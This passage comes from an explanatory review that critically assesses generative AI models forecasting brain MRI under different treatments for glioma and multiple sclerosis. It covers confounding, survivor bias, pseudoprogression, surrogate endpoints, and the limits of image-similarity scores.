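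When all patients receive nearly the same treatment, knowing the treatment does little to predict how one patient will differ from another, however strong the treatment's effect. The result therefore doesn't show that radiation and chemotherapy have no effect on the brain. A high similarity score also can't show that the model has learned the effect of treatment, since a version given no treatment information scored just as well. Fan and colleagues argue that, across the field, accuracy under the treatments patients received doesn't establish that predictions change correctly when the treatment changes.

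Huisman and colleagues also report that their generated scans change when they change the dose, the chemotherapy or the time, and they call this an important finding "indicating the model's reliability despite the small dataset". A model must respond to the dose to be useful for choosing one, but the response shows only that the input affects the output, not that the difference between two scans is an effect of treatment. The frailty-blind model in the invented example also responds strongly to its treatment input, and in models that use classifier-free guidance, a developer can increase the response by changing a software setting.

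The direction of the response is better evidence. The model predicts more tissue loss at higher doses, which agrees with earlier studies of patients after radiotherapy and makes it less likely that the response is arbitrary. This agreement doesn't establish the size of the effect, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to give up some tumour control to spare healthy brain. Huisman and colleagues say they generated the current simulations solely for demonstration, and warn that treatments far from those in the training data can lead to implausible predictions.

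Their longer-term plans would go much further beyond the data. They propose "virtual clinical trials", in which researchers compare hypothetical treatment policies before exposing patients to them. One suggestion is to spare the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain. They describe this policy as unexplored, which means no group of patients has received it. Any prediction about it would have to come from assumptions about how radiation affects tissue, and a specialist couldn't examine those assumptions because the model doesn't make them explicit.

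Fan and colleagues describe CaMeWM, a system for simulating liver tumour treatment that shows how software could enforce overlap. It simulates a treatment only if clinically comparable patients in its data received that treatment. A glioma model with the same rule would produce no output for most of the Amsterdam grid. This would make it safer for clinical use, though demonstrations of it would be less impressive.

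### Scores for choosing a treatment

Brain-WM reports 91.5 percent accuracy in "treatment planning", which is how often the model's choice among five treatment categories matched the next treatment in the patient's record. A match does not show that the treatment was a good decision. On 61 patients from other institutions, accuracy was 83.5 percent.

In the invented example, a program that recommended intensive treatment for every fit patient and standard treatment for every frail one would match the doctors' decisions in 160 of 200 cases, or 80 percent, even though the choice of treatment makes no difference to progression. A program can therefore score highly by learning doctors' habits, whether or not those habits help patients.

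Wang and colleagues' comparisons fit this reading. The general-purpose model GPT-5.1 scored 36.1 percent on the same task, while Hyperfusion, a simpler system that they trained on the same records as Brain-WM, scored 85.6 percent. Familiarity with how these patients' doctors work seems to account for most of the gap. Brain-WM scored 85.9 percent when the team trained it only to predict treatments, and 91.5 percent when they added scan generation and two design improvements. Learning how tumours change therefore helped it predict doctors' decisions. The study contains no data on whether patients would do better if doctors followed the model.

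CLARITY selects the therapy with the lowest predicted risk. Ding and colleagues scored its choices by how closely they matched the treatment doctors had given, not by patient survival. Their measure, an F1 score, falls when CLARITY adds a treatment the doctors did not give or omits one they did. CLARITY scored 57.1 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for GPT-5 on its own. On patients from another hospital, CLARITY scored 48.9 percent according to the paper's text and 50.2 percent according to its table.

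Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded treatment is "an observed clinical decision rather than a unique optimal treatment". This makes both high and low scores hard to interpret. If CLARITY sometimes found a better treatment than the doctors did, its score would fall.

They therefore added a second test, in which two medical experts compared CLARITY's recommendation with the doctors' treatment in 40 cases without knowing which was which. The experts judged the two equivalent in 60 percent of cases, preferred CLARITY's in 35 percent and preferred the doctors' in 5 percent. This is reasonable evidence that the recommendations look sensible to specialists. But the experts worked from a summary of each patient. A doctor at the bedside may have avoided a drug because the patient was too frail for it or had refused it. If the summary left that out, the doctor's choice would look worse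 than it was, and the experts, like the model, would not have accounted for the patient's frailty.

Ding and colleagues also compare CLARITY's results with studies in which neurosurgeons predicted the outcomes of high-grade glioma patients with about 40 percent accuracy, and write that CLARITY's accuracy is consistently higher. But CLARITY's 57.1 percent measures how well it matched doctors' prescriptions, so it can't be compared with the neurosurgeons' accuracy at predicting outcomes.

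### What each claim would need

Fan and colleagues use a scale of four capability levels, which they credit to Qazi and colleagues, to separate what a model can do from what its developers have shown. A model at a higher level also needs the evidence required for the levels below it.

| Level | What the model does | Minimum evidence before clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Forecasts the patient's course under usual care | Tests on later patients from other institutions, with calibrated uncertainty |
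| L2 | Forecasts the course under a stated treatment | Tests that predictions change in the right direction and by the right amount when the treatment changes |
| L3 | Compares treatments for the same patient | A treatment effect defined in advance, checks of overlap and of sensitivity to hidden confounding, and comparison with randomised trials |
| L4 | Plans treatment by searching through simulated futures | A safety case, staged trials in real patients, and monitoring after release |

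They place Brain-WM at L2 and CLARITY at L3. These ratings describe functions, not quality. A model can produce L3 comparisons without the evidence for L1. For example, the Amsterdam 2D model shows colour-coded differences between treatments, which is an L3 output, but its developers tested its accuracy on two patients from the same hospital as the training group.

A demonstration can mislead because moving from L2 to L3 on the scale takes almost no technical work but requires a different kind of evidence. A user only has to run the model twice and subtract one scan from the other.

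### What randomised trials add in multiple sclerosis

Favero and colleagues built their lesion-forecasting model on much better data, because the patients took part in randomised trials, where chance decided who received which drug. In the invented example, a coin toss would put about 50 fit and 50 frail patients in each treatment group, and both groups would show 40 percent progression. Randomisation roughly balances every other patient characteristic too, including those that nobody recorded.

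The OPERA I and OPERA II trials randomised patients between the two drugs the woman is considering, so the large average difference in new lesions between the drugs is an effect of treatment. A model that reproduces this difference has learned a real treatment effect.

Comparisons between other pairs of drugs are less secure. The BRAVO trial compared laquinimod, placebo and an intramuscular interferon, while DEFINE compared dimethyl fumarate with placebo. Researchers can compare laquinimod with dimethyl fumarate indirectly because both trials had a placebo group. OPERA has no treatment in common with BRAVO or DEFINE, so these data contain no randomised link between ocrelizumab and placebo or dimethyl fumarate.

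The model learned to generate lesion maps for dimethyl fumarate and ocrelizumab from patients in different trials, who may have differed in how active their disease was or which scanners their hospitals used. In the training data, every patient labelled "ocrelizumab" also took part in OPERA, so the model can't separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being in that trial. A neurologist can't tell from the example images in Favero and colleagues which comparisons rest on randomisation.

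The timing of the inputs also matters, because the main version of the model uses a one-year scan. If the woman has been on interferon for a year and her neurologist changes only the drug label to ocrelizumab, the model predicts her second year as if her one-year scan had developed on ocrelizumab. Patients very rarely have several new lesions after a year on ocrelizumab, so the prediction would be based on a small, atypical group. The retrained version avoids this problem because it uses only pre-treatment scans.

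Patients who leave a trial can undo part of the benefit of randomisation. Durso-Finley and colleagues used data from the same trials for their 2022 model, but excluded everyone who had missed a required scan. If patients on a weak drug tend to drop out when their disease flares up, those who remain will make the drug look better than it is.

### Why an average is not a prediction for one person

Even a perfect trial can't show a treatment's effect on an individual patient. Imagine a trial of two other drugs, A and B, in which new lesions appear in 40 percent of patients on A and 30 percent on B. B might protect 10 patients in every 100 and harm nobody, or it might protect all 40 who would have had lesions on A and cause lesions in 30 others who would have had none on A. The trial results would be the same in both cases. Enrolling more patients wouldn't show which is true, because the trial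 observes each patient on only one drug.

The woman's case is easier because ocrelizumab suppresses lesions so strongly that very few patients on it have new ones. On this measure, hardly anyone can be worse off with ocrelizumab than with interferon, and if she would develop lesions on interferon, ocrelizumab would very probably prevent them. She therefore needs to know how she would fare on interferon. Because that prediction concerns only one drug, researchers can test such predictions against real scans, although the model ranked interferon patients only modestly well.

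This limit is hard to see in generated scans because they show specific lesions in specific places under each drug. Which lesions appear depends partly on the random noise the software starts from. If it uses the same noise for both drugs, the two scans will tend to share features, and the difference between treatments will look clear. If it uses different noise, lesions may move or disappear even if the drugs are equally effective. Trial data can't show which way of pairing the scans is right, because no patient has ever been scanned under both drugs over the same period.

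Some researchers attempt individual counterfactuals by making stronger assumptions. In *Latent Causal Modeling for 3D Brain MRI Counterfactuals*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024) altered brain scans to show a different age or the absence of alcohol use disorder. They drew a diagram of which variables cause which, based on earlier findings about the size of certain brain regions. Their model compresses a person's scan and splits the result into a part that these variables explain and a remainder specific to the person. It keeps the remainder, changes the age or diagnosis, and puts the parts back together.

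The procedure is more explicit than running a generator twice, so a critic can dispute a particular arrow in the diagram. The result depends on the diagram being correct and on the assumption that the remainder would stay the same. Peng and colleagues checked whether the volumes of 24 brain structures in the generated scans were realistic, but this doesn't test whether the arrows are correct. The method is also harder to apply to a treatment decision, because it gets the personal remainder from an existing scan, and the chance events that will shape the patient's next two years haven't happened yet.

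### Models that estimate the effect directly

A more modest approach is to predict the average effect for similar patients and test it on groups. Durso-Finley and colleagues did this in 2022 with 1,817 patients from the four trials. Their network takes the baseline scans, the lesion outlines and a few clinical facts as input, then splits into five branches, one for placebo and one for each of four drugs. Each branch is trained only on patients who received that treatment, while the shared part is trained on all patients. For a new patient, the network predicts the number of new or enlarging lesions under each treatment. The estimated effect of a drug is its predicted number minus the number predicted for placebo.

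To test the estimates, the team sorted patients by predicted effect and divided them into thirds. Within each third, they compared the real lesion counts of patients given the drug with those of patients given placebo. The third with the largest predicted benefit had a significantly greater reduction in lesions than the group as a whole, and the third with the smallest predicted benefit had a smaller one. For drugs that shared a trial with placebo, this comparison provides evidence about the effect of treatment that no similarity score can. The evidence is weaker for ocrelizumab, because the patients given it and those given placebo were in different trials.

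The team also turned the estimates into recommendations with an adjustable penalty for stronger drugs:

$$\hat\tau^*_t(x) = \hat\tau_t(x) + c_t\lambda$$

Here $\hat\tau_t(x)$ is the predicted change in lesions on drug $t$, and $c_t$ is 1, 2 or 3 for a drug of lower, moderate or high efficacy. The doctor and patient choose $\lambda$, the number of extra lesions they would accept to avoid moving up one efficacy level. The tool recommends the drug with the lowest total. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a high-efficacy drug would prevent five lesions while a lower-efficacy drug would prevent four, the totals are −2 and −3, and the tool recommends the lower-efficacy drug. A pair of generated scans does not show this trade-off, which is central to the woman's decision.

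Patients who happened to receive the recommended drug did better on the penalised lesion count than those who did not, at every value of $\lambda$ the team tried. This is weak evidence that personalisation helps, because with a low penalty the tool will recommend the strongest drug to most patients, and they would do better on it anyway. A stricter test would compare the tool with a rule that gives everyone the drug with the best average result. The team also states that it can't evaluate the predictions for individual patients, because there are no true answers to compare them with.

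The same group later built a model that predicts disability, described in *Probabilistic Temporal Prediction of Continuous Disease Trajectories and Treatment Effects* (Durso-Finley, Barile and colleagues). They used data from more than 3,600 patients in six randomised trials. The model forecasts a patient's score on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, which runs from 0 (no disability) to 10 (death), over 96 weeks. It runs each forecast 30 times with different random disturbances, and the team used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. When they kept only the 30 percent of natalizumab patients with the least uncertain forecasts, the squared error fell by more than 80 percent. A doctor could use this measure to decide when to disregard a forecast.

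Favero and colleagues' model has weaker evidence on treatment effects than the 2022 model. They report that predicted responders benefited more than predicted non-responders, but they define benefit as a difference between predicted disability scores. This is partly circular, because they sort patients by a prediction and then find that the prediction differs between the groups. The 2022 test used lesions that radiologists had counted on real scans. Favero and colleagues have the same kind of trial data, so they could apply that test to their model by counting the lesions in each pair of generated maps.

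## Biology that a generated scan leaves out

A model that perfectly predicted how every treatment would change a patient's scan could still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, because a scan is an incomplete record of disease. Some of the relevant biology is recorded, for example in a pathology report or on a neighbouring slice, but the developers did not include it in the model. Other biology does not show on MRI at all. More inputs and data can fix the developers' omissions, but they will not help with processes that no scan records, because a generative model learns by reproducing scans.

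### What the glioma models are missing

Pathologists test glioblastomas for MGMT methylation, a chemical change that silences a DNA-repair gene and makes the tumour more vulnerable to temozolomide. According to *Single Institution Retrospective Study to Determine Time to First True Progression*, patients with this change respond better to the drug and live longer. They also have more pseudoprogression, at reported rates as high as 90 percent. Two patients with identical scans can therefore have different prospects on the same treatment if only one has a methylated tumour.

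TaDiff, both Amsterdam models and Brain-WM would give those two men the same forecast, because none of them takes molecular markers as an input. The same is true of GliomaDiff, which was designed to predict a tumour's spread from two earlier scans and the radiation dose map (Kebaili, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Task Diffusion Approach For Prediction of Glioma Tumor Progression*). CLARITY uses genetic markers but produces no scan. Old records may not supply all the missing markers. *Volumetric MRI-based response assessment and prognostic value in newly diagnosed glioblastoma* (Heugenhauser, Orth and colleagues, 2026) studied 137 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, 38 of whom had no MGMT result.

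Generated scans also leave out the effects of later surgery. One of the two patients in the Amsterdam 2D model's test group had an operation after radiotherapy, and Huisman and colleagues excluded the later scans because the model can't predict whether a patient will have surgery. That is reasonable for measuring image quality, but surgeons usually operate again because the tumour has returned. In the Innsbruck cohort, laboratory examination confirmed a growing tumour in every patient who had a repeat operation. Excluding scans after surgery therefore tends to remove patients who did badly, so the reported accuracy applies mostly to patients who did better.

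Some models also cover only part of the brain. The Amsterdam 2D model was trained on slices that cover most of the upper brain but leave out much of the brainstem and cerebellum. For multiple sclerosis, Favero and colleagues use 15 slices, each 3 millimetres thick, that together span 4.5 centimetres. They include none of the spinal cord, where a small lesion can weaken both legs.

### Growth that may not be tumour

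Pseudoprogression is harder to deal with because the misleading change also appears in the real scan. Radiotherapy and temozolomide inflame tissue and make blood vessels leak, so more contrast agent enters the brain and the bright area grows. *Efficacy Endpoint Standardization in Adult Primary CNS Tumor Trials* (Watanabe, Nonaka and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at roughly 10 to 30 percent of glioblastoma patients, typically within three months of treatment. The review *RANO 2.0* gives up to 40 percent within 12 weeks.

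Under the current RANO criteria, from 2023, doctors deal with this by waiting. They compare each scan with one taken about four weeks after radiotherapy, and an increase of more than 40 percent in tumour volume counts as progression. If the growth appears within 12 weeks of radiotherapy and the patient is otherwise stable, a second scan at least four weeks later must confirm it. After 12 weeks, doctors don't normally need that confirmation.

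The Innsbruck data suggest that the 12-week window is too short. Heugenhauser and colleagues found pseudoprogression in 24 of their 137 patients (17.5 percent), but only four of these cases appeared within 12 weeks, and the median time to appearance was 19 weeks. The hospital's scanning schedule probably explains part of the delay, since patients were scanned about a month after radiotherapy and then every three months. Even so, a doctor who followed the 12-week rule could have mistaken most of these cases for a growing tumour.

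Suppose a model correctly predicts that the bright area in the 58-year-old man's brain will be 50 percent larger four months after radiotherapy. His doctor might conclude that the planned treatment will fail and choose another, although the tumour itself might be shrinking. If a real scan showed the same growth, the doctor could wait a month and scan him again. The model could also generate a scan for a month later, but it would contain no new information about the patient.

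Huisman and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that doctors could apply the RANO criteria to generated scans. They also suggest that predicting the course over many months could help distinguish early pseudoprogression, later radiation damage and true growth, because each tends to appear at a different time. This could work if the model had learned those patterns from patients with known diagnoses, but it was trained on 21 patients, and nothing in its inputs identified those with pseudoprogression, perhaps two to eight of them at published rates. The RANO criteria also include steroid dose and the patient's neurological condition, neither of which the model predicts.

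Radiation necrosis, the death of brain tissue after radiotherapy, can also look like a returning tumour. *Dynamic Contrast-Enhanced MRI in Neuro-Oncology* gives a rate of 5 to 25 percent and an onset 3 to 40 months after treatment, but cites a study that confirmed cases by examining tissue and found a rate of only about 5 percent. *Obstacles and Trials in Treating Primary Brain Tumors* reports severe necrosis in fewer than 3 percent of patients who receive standard daily doses, yet gives a range of 9.8 to 44.4 percent for necrosis in glioma. The studies differ in dose and length of follow-up, but they probably also disagree partly because necrosis is hard to diagnose on a scan. Even a biopsy can be wrong, because the needle may miss the part of the lesion that contains tumour. Developers would therefore have few fully reliable diagnoses for training a model to tell necrosis from tumour.

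### Shrinkage that does not lengthen life

Bevacizumab, which doctors use mainly when glioblastoma returns, can make the disease look less severe on a scan than it is. It blocks a signal that makes tumour vessels leaky, so less contrast agent escapes and the bright area on the scan can fade within one or two days, according to *Pitfalls in the Neuroimaging of Glioblastoma*. Radiologists call this a pseudoresponse. *Modified Criteria for Radiographic Response Assessment in Glioblastoma Clinical Trials* reports that tumours appeared to respond in 28 to 63 percent of patients on bevacizumab, compared with fewer than 10 percent on other chemotherapies, but reports no difference in overall survival. The drug does reduce swelling, which can relieve symptoms.

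A glioma treated with bevacizumab may keep spreading without taking up contrast. *Clinical and radiographic prognostic factors in recurrent contrast-enhancing IDH-mutant gliomas* followed 97 patients with a genetically distinct type of glioma after they started the drug. The tumour progressed in 83 of them, and in 32 of those the growth did not show up as contrast enhancement. For this reason, the current RANO criteria still count T2-FLAIR changes in glioblastoma when a patient takes a drug like bevacizumab, although they mostly disregard these changes otherwise.

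None of the glioma generators described so far has a treatment input for bevacizumab. Wang and colleagues could add the drug to Brain-WM as a sixth category, and with enough examples the model would learn that bright areas fade on bevacizumab. The generated scan would then be accurate, but a doctor who concluded from it that the tumour was shrinking could be wrong.

The underlying problem is the use of surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for outcomes that matter to patients, such as disability or death. Trials of glioblastoma drugs often use progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. In the Innsbruck cohort, its correlation with overall survival was 0.50 under the original RANO criteria, 0.66 under the current ones and 0.70 under a modified version that requires every progression to be confirmed. Patients whose scans stay stable tend to live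 longer, but a treatment that keeps scans stable doesn't necessarily extend survival.

A randomised trial tested whether adding a second course of radiotherapy to bevacizumab would help 182 patients with recurrent glioblastoma. *Reirradiation for recurrent glioblastoma* reports that median progression-free survival rose from 3.8 to 7.1 months, but overall survival was 10.1 months with the radiotherapy and 9.7 without it. A perfect generator would have shown an advantage for radiotherapy at five months, and a patient might have accepted the treatment in the hope of living longer.

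Counting progressions can make a treatment look good even when patients are dying sooner. In *Post-Recurrence Outcomes Associated with a Bevacizumab-Containing First-Recurrence Strategy in Glioblastoma*, a 2026 hospital study, patients whose treatment included bevacizumab had documented progression at 0.29 times the rate of other patients but died at 1.40 times the rate (confidence interval 0.93 to 2.10). Doctors chose the treatments, so confounding by indication may explain some of this, and the interval includes 1, so the death rates may not have differed. But some patients died before any scan had documented progression, which partly explains the low progression rate.

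### Disability without new lesions

The woman choosing between interferon and ocrelizumab wants to avoid disability, and new lesions account for only part of it. These lesions form when immune cells enter the brain from the blood. Disability can also build up slowly, through persistent inflammation inside the brain and gradual loss of nerve fibres. Neurologists call this progression independent of relapse activity, or PIRA. The review *Progressive multiple sclerosis* estimates that PIRA made up about 70 to 90 percent of the events in which disability worsened during randomised trials. That figure overstates how much worsening a lesion forecast would miss, because a patient with no relapses can still develop new lesions.

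The Swiss study *Comparative effectiveness of teriflunomide and ocrelizumab on smoldering activity in multiple sclerosis* compared 128 patients on ocrelizumab with 128 similar patients on teriflunomide, a weaker drug. Disability worsened without a relapse in 35 of the 256 patients, and 32 of them also met a stricter definition that rules out new activity on MRI. About one patient in eight therefore got worse in a way that even a perfect lesion forecast would not have predicted.

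Of the 35 patients, 21 were taking ocrelizumab and 14 teriflunomide. The ocrelizumab group was followed for longer, but after adjusting for that, the study found no significant difference between the drugs. The confidence interval for the rate on teriflunomide was wide, from 0.4 to 1.6 times the rate on ocrelizumab. A generated lesion map would probably show a clear advantage for ocrelizumab, and the woman could easily assume that the drug protects her as well against slow worsening as it does against lesions.

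Yong and Camara-Lemarroy (2025), in *Progression independent of relapsing biology in multiple sclerosis*, found far fewer cases among 823 patients in Calgary, Canada. Between 3.5 and 3.8 percent worsened without relapses or MRI activity, and the rate was nearly the same on all four drugs studied, including ocrelizumab. But they excluded patients whose disability had fluctuated and those whose diagnosis had changed to secondary progressive disease, the stage in which disability typically worsens steadily. The second exclusion removed some of the patients in whom slow progression matters most. Both studies found some cases, though the rate depends heavily on the definition and the length of follow-up.

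The woman is 34, so she may face little risk of lasting worsening without relapses in the next two years, the period the model covers. In *Quality of life is decreased in persons with relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis*, 24 of 125 patients had such worsening, and their average age was 49, compared with 33 for the rest. The long-term consequences are serious, however. *Persistent progression independent of relapse activity in multiple sclerosis* cites an eightfold higher risk of reaching a score of 6 on the disability scale, at which a person needs a stick to walk about 100 metres.

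Ocrelizumab may still help. *Progressive multiple sclerosis* reports that it reduced this kind of worsening in the OPERA trials, which were randomised and so provide stronger evidence than the Swiss comparison. But the trials measured that reduction by examining patients repeatedly, and a map of new lesions can't show it.

Developers could narrow the gap. Patients with this kind of progression lose brain volume faster, particularly grey matter, and MRI can measure that loss, although routine MRI mostly misses the inflammation itself. Favero and colleagues suggest adding clinical and genetic data to their lesion model, and another of the group's models already forecasts disability.

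### Drug harms that a lesion map cannot show

Some harms of multiple sclerosis drugs do not appear on a brain scan, such as the infections that ocrelizumab makes more likely or the liver injury that interferon can cause. Doctors who compare lesion maps will therefore tend to favour the stronger drug, unless they apply a penalty for such harms like the one in Durso-Finley and colleagues' 2022 model.

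Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), by contrast, does appear on MRI. It is a brain infection caused by the JC virus, which many adults carry without symptoms. When a drug weakens the immune defences that control the virus, the infection can destroy white matter and cause severe disability or death. Natalizumab, an antibody that keeps immune cells out of the brain, carries the best-known risk, but doctors have also reported rare cases with dimethyl fumarate, one of the drugs in Favero and colleagues' data.

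If a drug caused PML in one patient in 10,000, a group of 574 patients, the largest in the McGill dataset, would have a 94 percent chance of containing no case, so the model would probably have no example to learn from. Even with one, it would have to predict an infection from a scan taken before the infection began. A blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML gives a doctor more useful information.

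Stopping a drug can also be dangerous. Some patients who stop natalizumab or fingolimod, which traps immune cells in the lymph nodes, have a rebound within months, with more new lesions than they had before treatment. The McGill model includes neither drug and has no input for stopping a drug. A doctor might enter "placebo" as the nearest equivalent, but the placebo patients in the trials had not recently stopped a strong drug, so the model would predict ordinary untreated disease.

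A patient who does well on natalizumab for two years may then test positive for the JC virus and have to choose between staying on the drug, with a growing risk of PML, and stopping it, with a possible rebound. A two-year trajectory generated before she started the drug would show its benefits but end just as she had to make that choice.

### When a shrinking brain is hard to interpret

Even a clear change in the brain can be difficult to interpret. The Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. In large trials, patients on these drugs declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo, but their brains lost more volume overall and their fluid-filled ventricles grew more.

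In Alzheimer's disease, faster brain shrinkage normally means faster loss of nerve cells, so the faster shrinkage seen with amyloid-clearing drugs looks like harm. But the drugs may reduce the brain's volume by clearing away amyloid and the inflammation and fluid around it, without killing nerve cells. An early amyloid vaccine gave a similar result in 2005. Patients who developed antibodies lost more brain volume than those on placebo, but did no worse on tests of thinking.

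The reassuring explanation isn't proven. Ventricles have tended to grow most on the drugs that most often cause brain swelling and small bleeds, which suggests that injury may play a part. Trials lasting 18 months can't show whether the extra loss of volume matters ten years later.

A generator trained on these trials could correctly predict that a patient's ventricles would be larger on lecanemab than on placebo. A doctor who took this as a sign of damage might withhold a drug that would help, while one who had learned to ignore shrinkage might overlook a real injury. Similarly, the Amsterdam 2D model predicts tissue loss at higher radiation doses, but its forecast doesn't show how much of that loss is injury and how much is swelling that goes down after treatment, which also reduces brain volume.

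### Late scans come only from survivors

Patients have to be alive to have a scan, and usually well enough to travel to hospital. Most people with glioblastoma die within two years, so scans taken that late come from an unusually fortunate group. For a future day $t$, a glioma generator in effect learns

$$p(\text{scan at } t \mid \text{baseline scan},\ \text{treatment},\ \text{alive and scanned at } t)$$

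It doesn't learn the probability that the patient will be alive to have the scan.

Researchers often require several scans per patient, which further favors patients who live longer. Heugenhauser and colleagues included 137 of 442 people in Innsbruck with a glioblastoma diagnosis, partly because each needed at least three follow-up scans after the first postoperative scan. All 137 were alive at eight months, and their median survival was 20.7 months, compared with the usual 15 or so. Kebaili and colleagues kept 112 of 180 patients after requiring three scans each and removing faulty data. Only 11 of the 300 predictions in their test data were for more than a year ahead.

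Selection can also reverse a comparison between treatments. The following figures are invented.

| Treatment | Alive at two years | Survivors with a stable scan | All patients alive with a stable scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 100 |
| B | 30 of 100 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 100 |

Treatment A is better because twice as many patients survive on it as on treatment B, and more are alive with a stable scan. But a model trained on the two-year scans would usually generate a stable scan for B and would do so only half the time for A. B looks better because its sickest patients died before they could be scanned at two years. Randomising patients at the start wouldn't prevent this, because these deaths happen after treatment begins.

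Huisman and colleagues generated scans as late as day 720, almost two years after baseline. They acknowledge that their model has "no built-in upper limit on the plausibility of long-term outcomes" and suggest linking it to a survival model that would penalise images beyond the expected lifespan. That would stop the software from producing a scan for a date the patient is unlikely to reach, but it wouldn't correct the comparison in the table. For that, a doctor would need to see the chance of survival under each treatment next to the scan.

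### What a growth equation can and cannot add

Some developers hope to make generated scans more biologically realistic by basing them on equations for tumour growth. Biller, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *TumorFlow*, combine an image generator with the Fisher-Kolmogorov equation:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot (D\,\nabla C) + \rho\, C(1-C)$$

Here $C$ is the concentration of tumour cells at each point in the brain, from 0 to 1. The first term on the right describes cells spreading into neighbouring tissue at a rate set by $D$. The second describes cells multiplying at a rate set by $\rho$, with growth slowing as the tissue fills up.

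TumorFlow estimates a concentration map that fits the tumour visible on a scan taken before surgery. It then uses the equation to project the map forward in time, and the generator produces an MRI to match each new map. The generator starts each image from a partly noised version of the previous one to keep the patient's anatomy stable.

This makes the predicted tumour grow out of the existing one. It also represents the thinly spread tumour cells beyond the visible edge that routine MRI misses. Like other mechanistic simulations, it has growth settings that a specialist can dispute. Biller and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.03 per day and $D$ to 0.28 square millimetres per day. At that value of $\rho$, a sparse population of tumour cells doubles about every 23 days. In uniform tissue, the standard formula for the speed of the tumour's edge, $2\sqrt{D\rho}$, gives about 0.18 millimetres a day,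 or more than 6 centimetres over the 50 weeks of their example forecast, which may be too fast for a particular patient.

The evidence that the forecasts are right is weaker. The tumours in the generated scans overlapped by about 75 percent with those the growth equation predicted. This measures how well the images follow the equation, but not whether patients' tumours follow it. Biller and colleagues also compared generated scans with real follow-up scans from two patients, and the model reproduced a new tumour deposit that appeared in one of them at week 45. But for that comparison they fitted the concentration map separately at each time point, so the map already gave the model information about where the tumour had gone.

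TumorFlow also has no treatment input. Its generator was trained only on scans taken before surgery, and Biller and colleagues note that this training did not include surgical cavities. They leave treatment response to future work. The simplest extension would be to add a term for cells killed by radiation or temozolomide to the equation, so that a higher dose would produce a smaller tumour.

The generator doesn't account for pseudoprogression or pseudoresponse. In scans taken before treatment, a bright area usually means dense tumour, so the generator has learned to make the image brighter where tumour cell density, $C$, is high. After radiotherapy, leaking vessels can make tissue bright even where there are few tumour cells, which is pseudoprogression. Bevacizumab can cause pseudoresponse by making tissue dark where there are still many tumour cells. To represent these effects, the system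 would need a separate variable for how much the vessels leak, and scans from treated patients to show how each treatment changes it.

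## Why a realistic scan can be wrong and how its uncertainty is measured

A generated scan can omit or misplace even a change that would show clearly on MRI. It can still look sharp, and it can score well against the real follow-up scan because the usual accuracy scores average over the whole image and a new lesion fills very little of it.

### What the accuracy scores measure

The simplest score is the mean squared error. Software subtracts the generated scan from the real one at every voxel, squares the differences and averages them:

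$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of voxel $i$ in the real scan, $\hat{x}_i$ is its brightness in the generated scan, and $N$ is the number of voxels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error in decibels, relative to the highest possible brightness:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\max^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Higher values are better, and halving the squared error adds about 3 decibels. The third common score, structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results. A value of 1 means the images are identical.

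For the Amsterdam 2D model, Huisman and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.008 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 22.8 decibels and a structural similarity of 0.88. An unchanged copy of the baseline scan would probably also score well on structural similarity, because most of a brain looks the same from one scan to the next. The PSNR falls between the values that *Augmented Intelligence for Multimodal Virtual Biopsy in Breast Cancer* (2025) rates as poor (24 decibels) and bad (21). Those ratings may not carry over to brain scans, because PSNR depends heavily on how the software scales brightness, as *M3-Score* (2026) notes.

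Suppose a lesion fills 0.1 percent of the image and is 0.4 brighter than its surroundings. If the model leaves it out, the mean squared error rises by 0.001 × 0.4², or 0.00016. That is 2 percent of the reported 0.008, and it lowers the PSNR by about 0.09 decibels. The PSNR had a standard deviation of 4 decibels across the model's test slices, so nobody could detect the omission from the score. Favero and colleagues write that new or enlarging lesions typically make up less than 0.1 percent of brain tissue.

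Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, did a similar calculation for software that builds an image from incomplete scanner data. Erasing a small stroke about 6 millimetres across would change whole-brain PSNR by about 0.03 decibels, even if the error inside the lesion were a hundred times the error elsewhere. They also reviewed 263 studies of such software. Only 18 recorded both an image score and a human reader's assessment of the same data, and none reported how closely the scores tracked radiologists' diagnostic ratings.

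Averaged scores can reward a model for leaving lesions out. Suppose one new lesion will appear at one of ten equally likely sites. A model that draws no lesion adds 0.00016 to the error. A model that draws the lesion at a randomly chosen site usually makes two mistakes, a missing lesion and a false one, and adds about 0.00029 on average. The empty scan scores better, although only the scan with a lesion would show a doctor that the disease is active. Favero and colleagues similarly argue that standard scores may penalise a valid prediction because the patient's real outcome was only one of several plausible ones.

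Structural similarity scores can miss visible deterioration in an image. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) reports that when Breger and colleagues discarded increasing amounts of the scanner data behind a set of brain images, the images visibly deteriorated but their similarity scores stayed fairly stable.

Other scores compare a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, tested many of these scores by damaging real lung CT scans and chest X-rays in 233 controlled ways, such as blurring them or deforming organs. No single score detected every kind of damage. Combining scores helped, but a collection can look right overall even if individual scans are matched to the wrong patients.

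### Invented and erased structures

A generator has to fill every voxel, even where the patient's scan and treatment provide little information. It fills those voxels with patterns that were common in its training scans, so its mistakes tend to look like anatomy. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces an example in which reconstruction software added a sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface, that was not in the original image.

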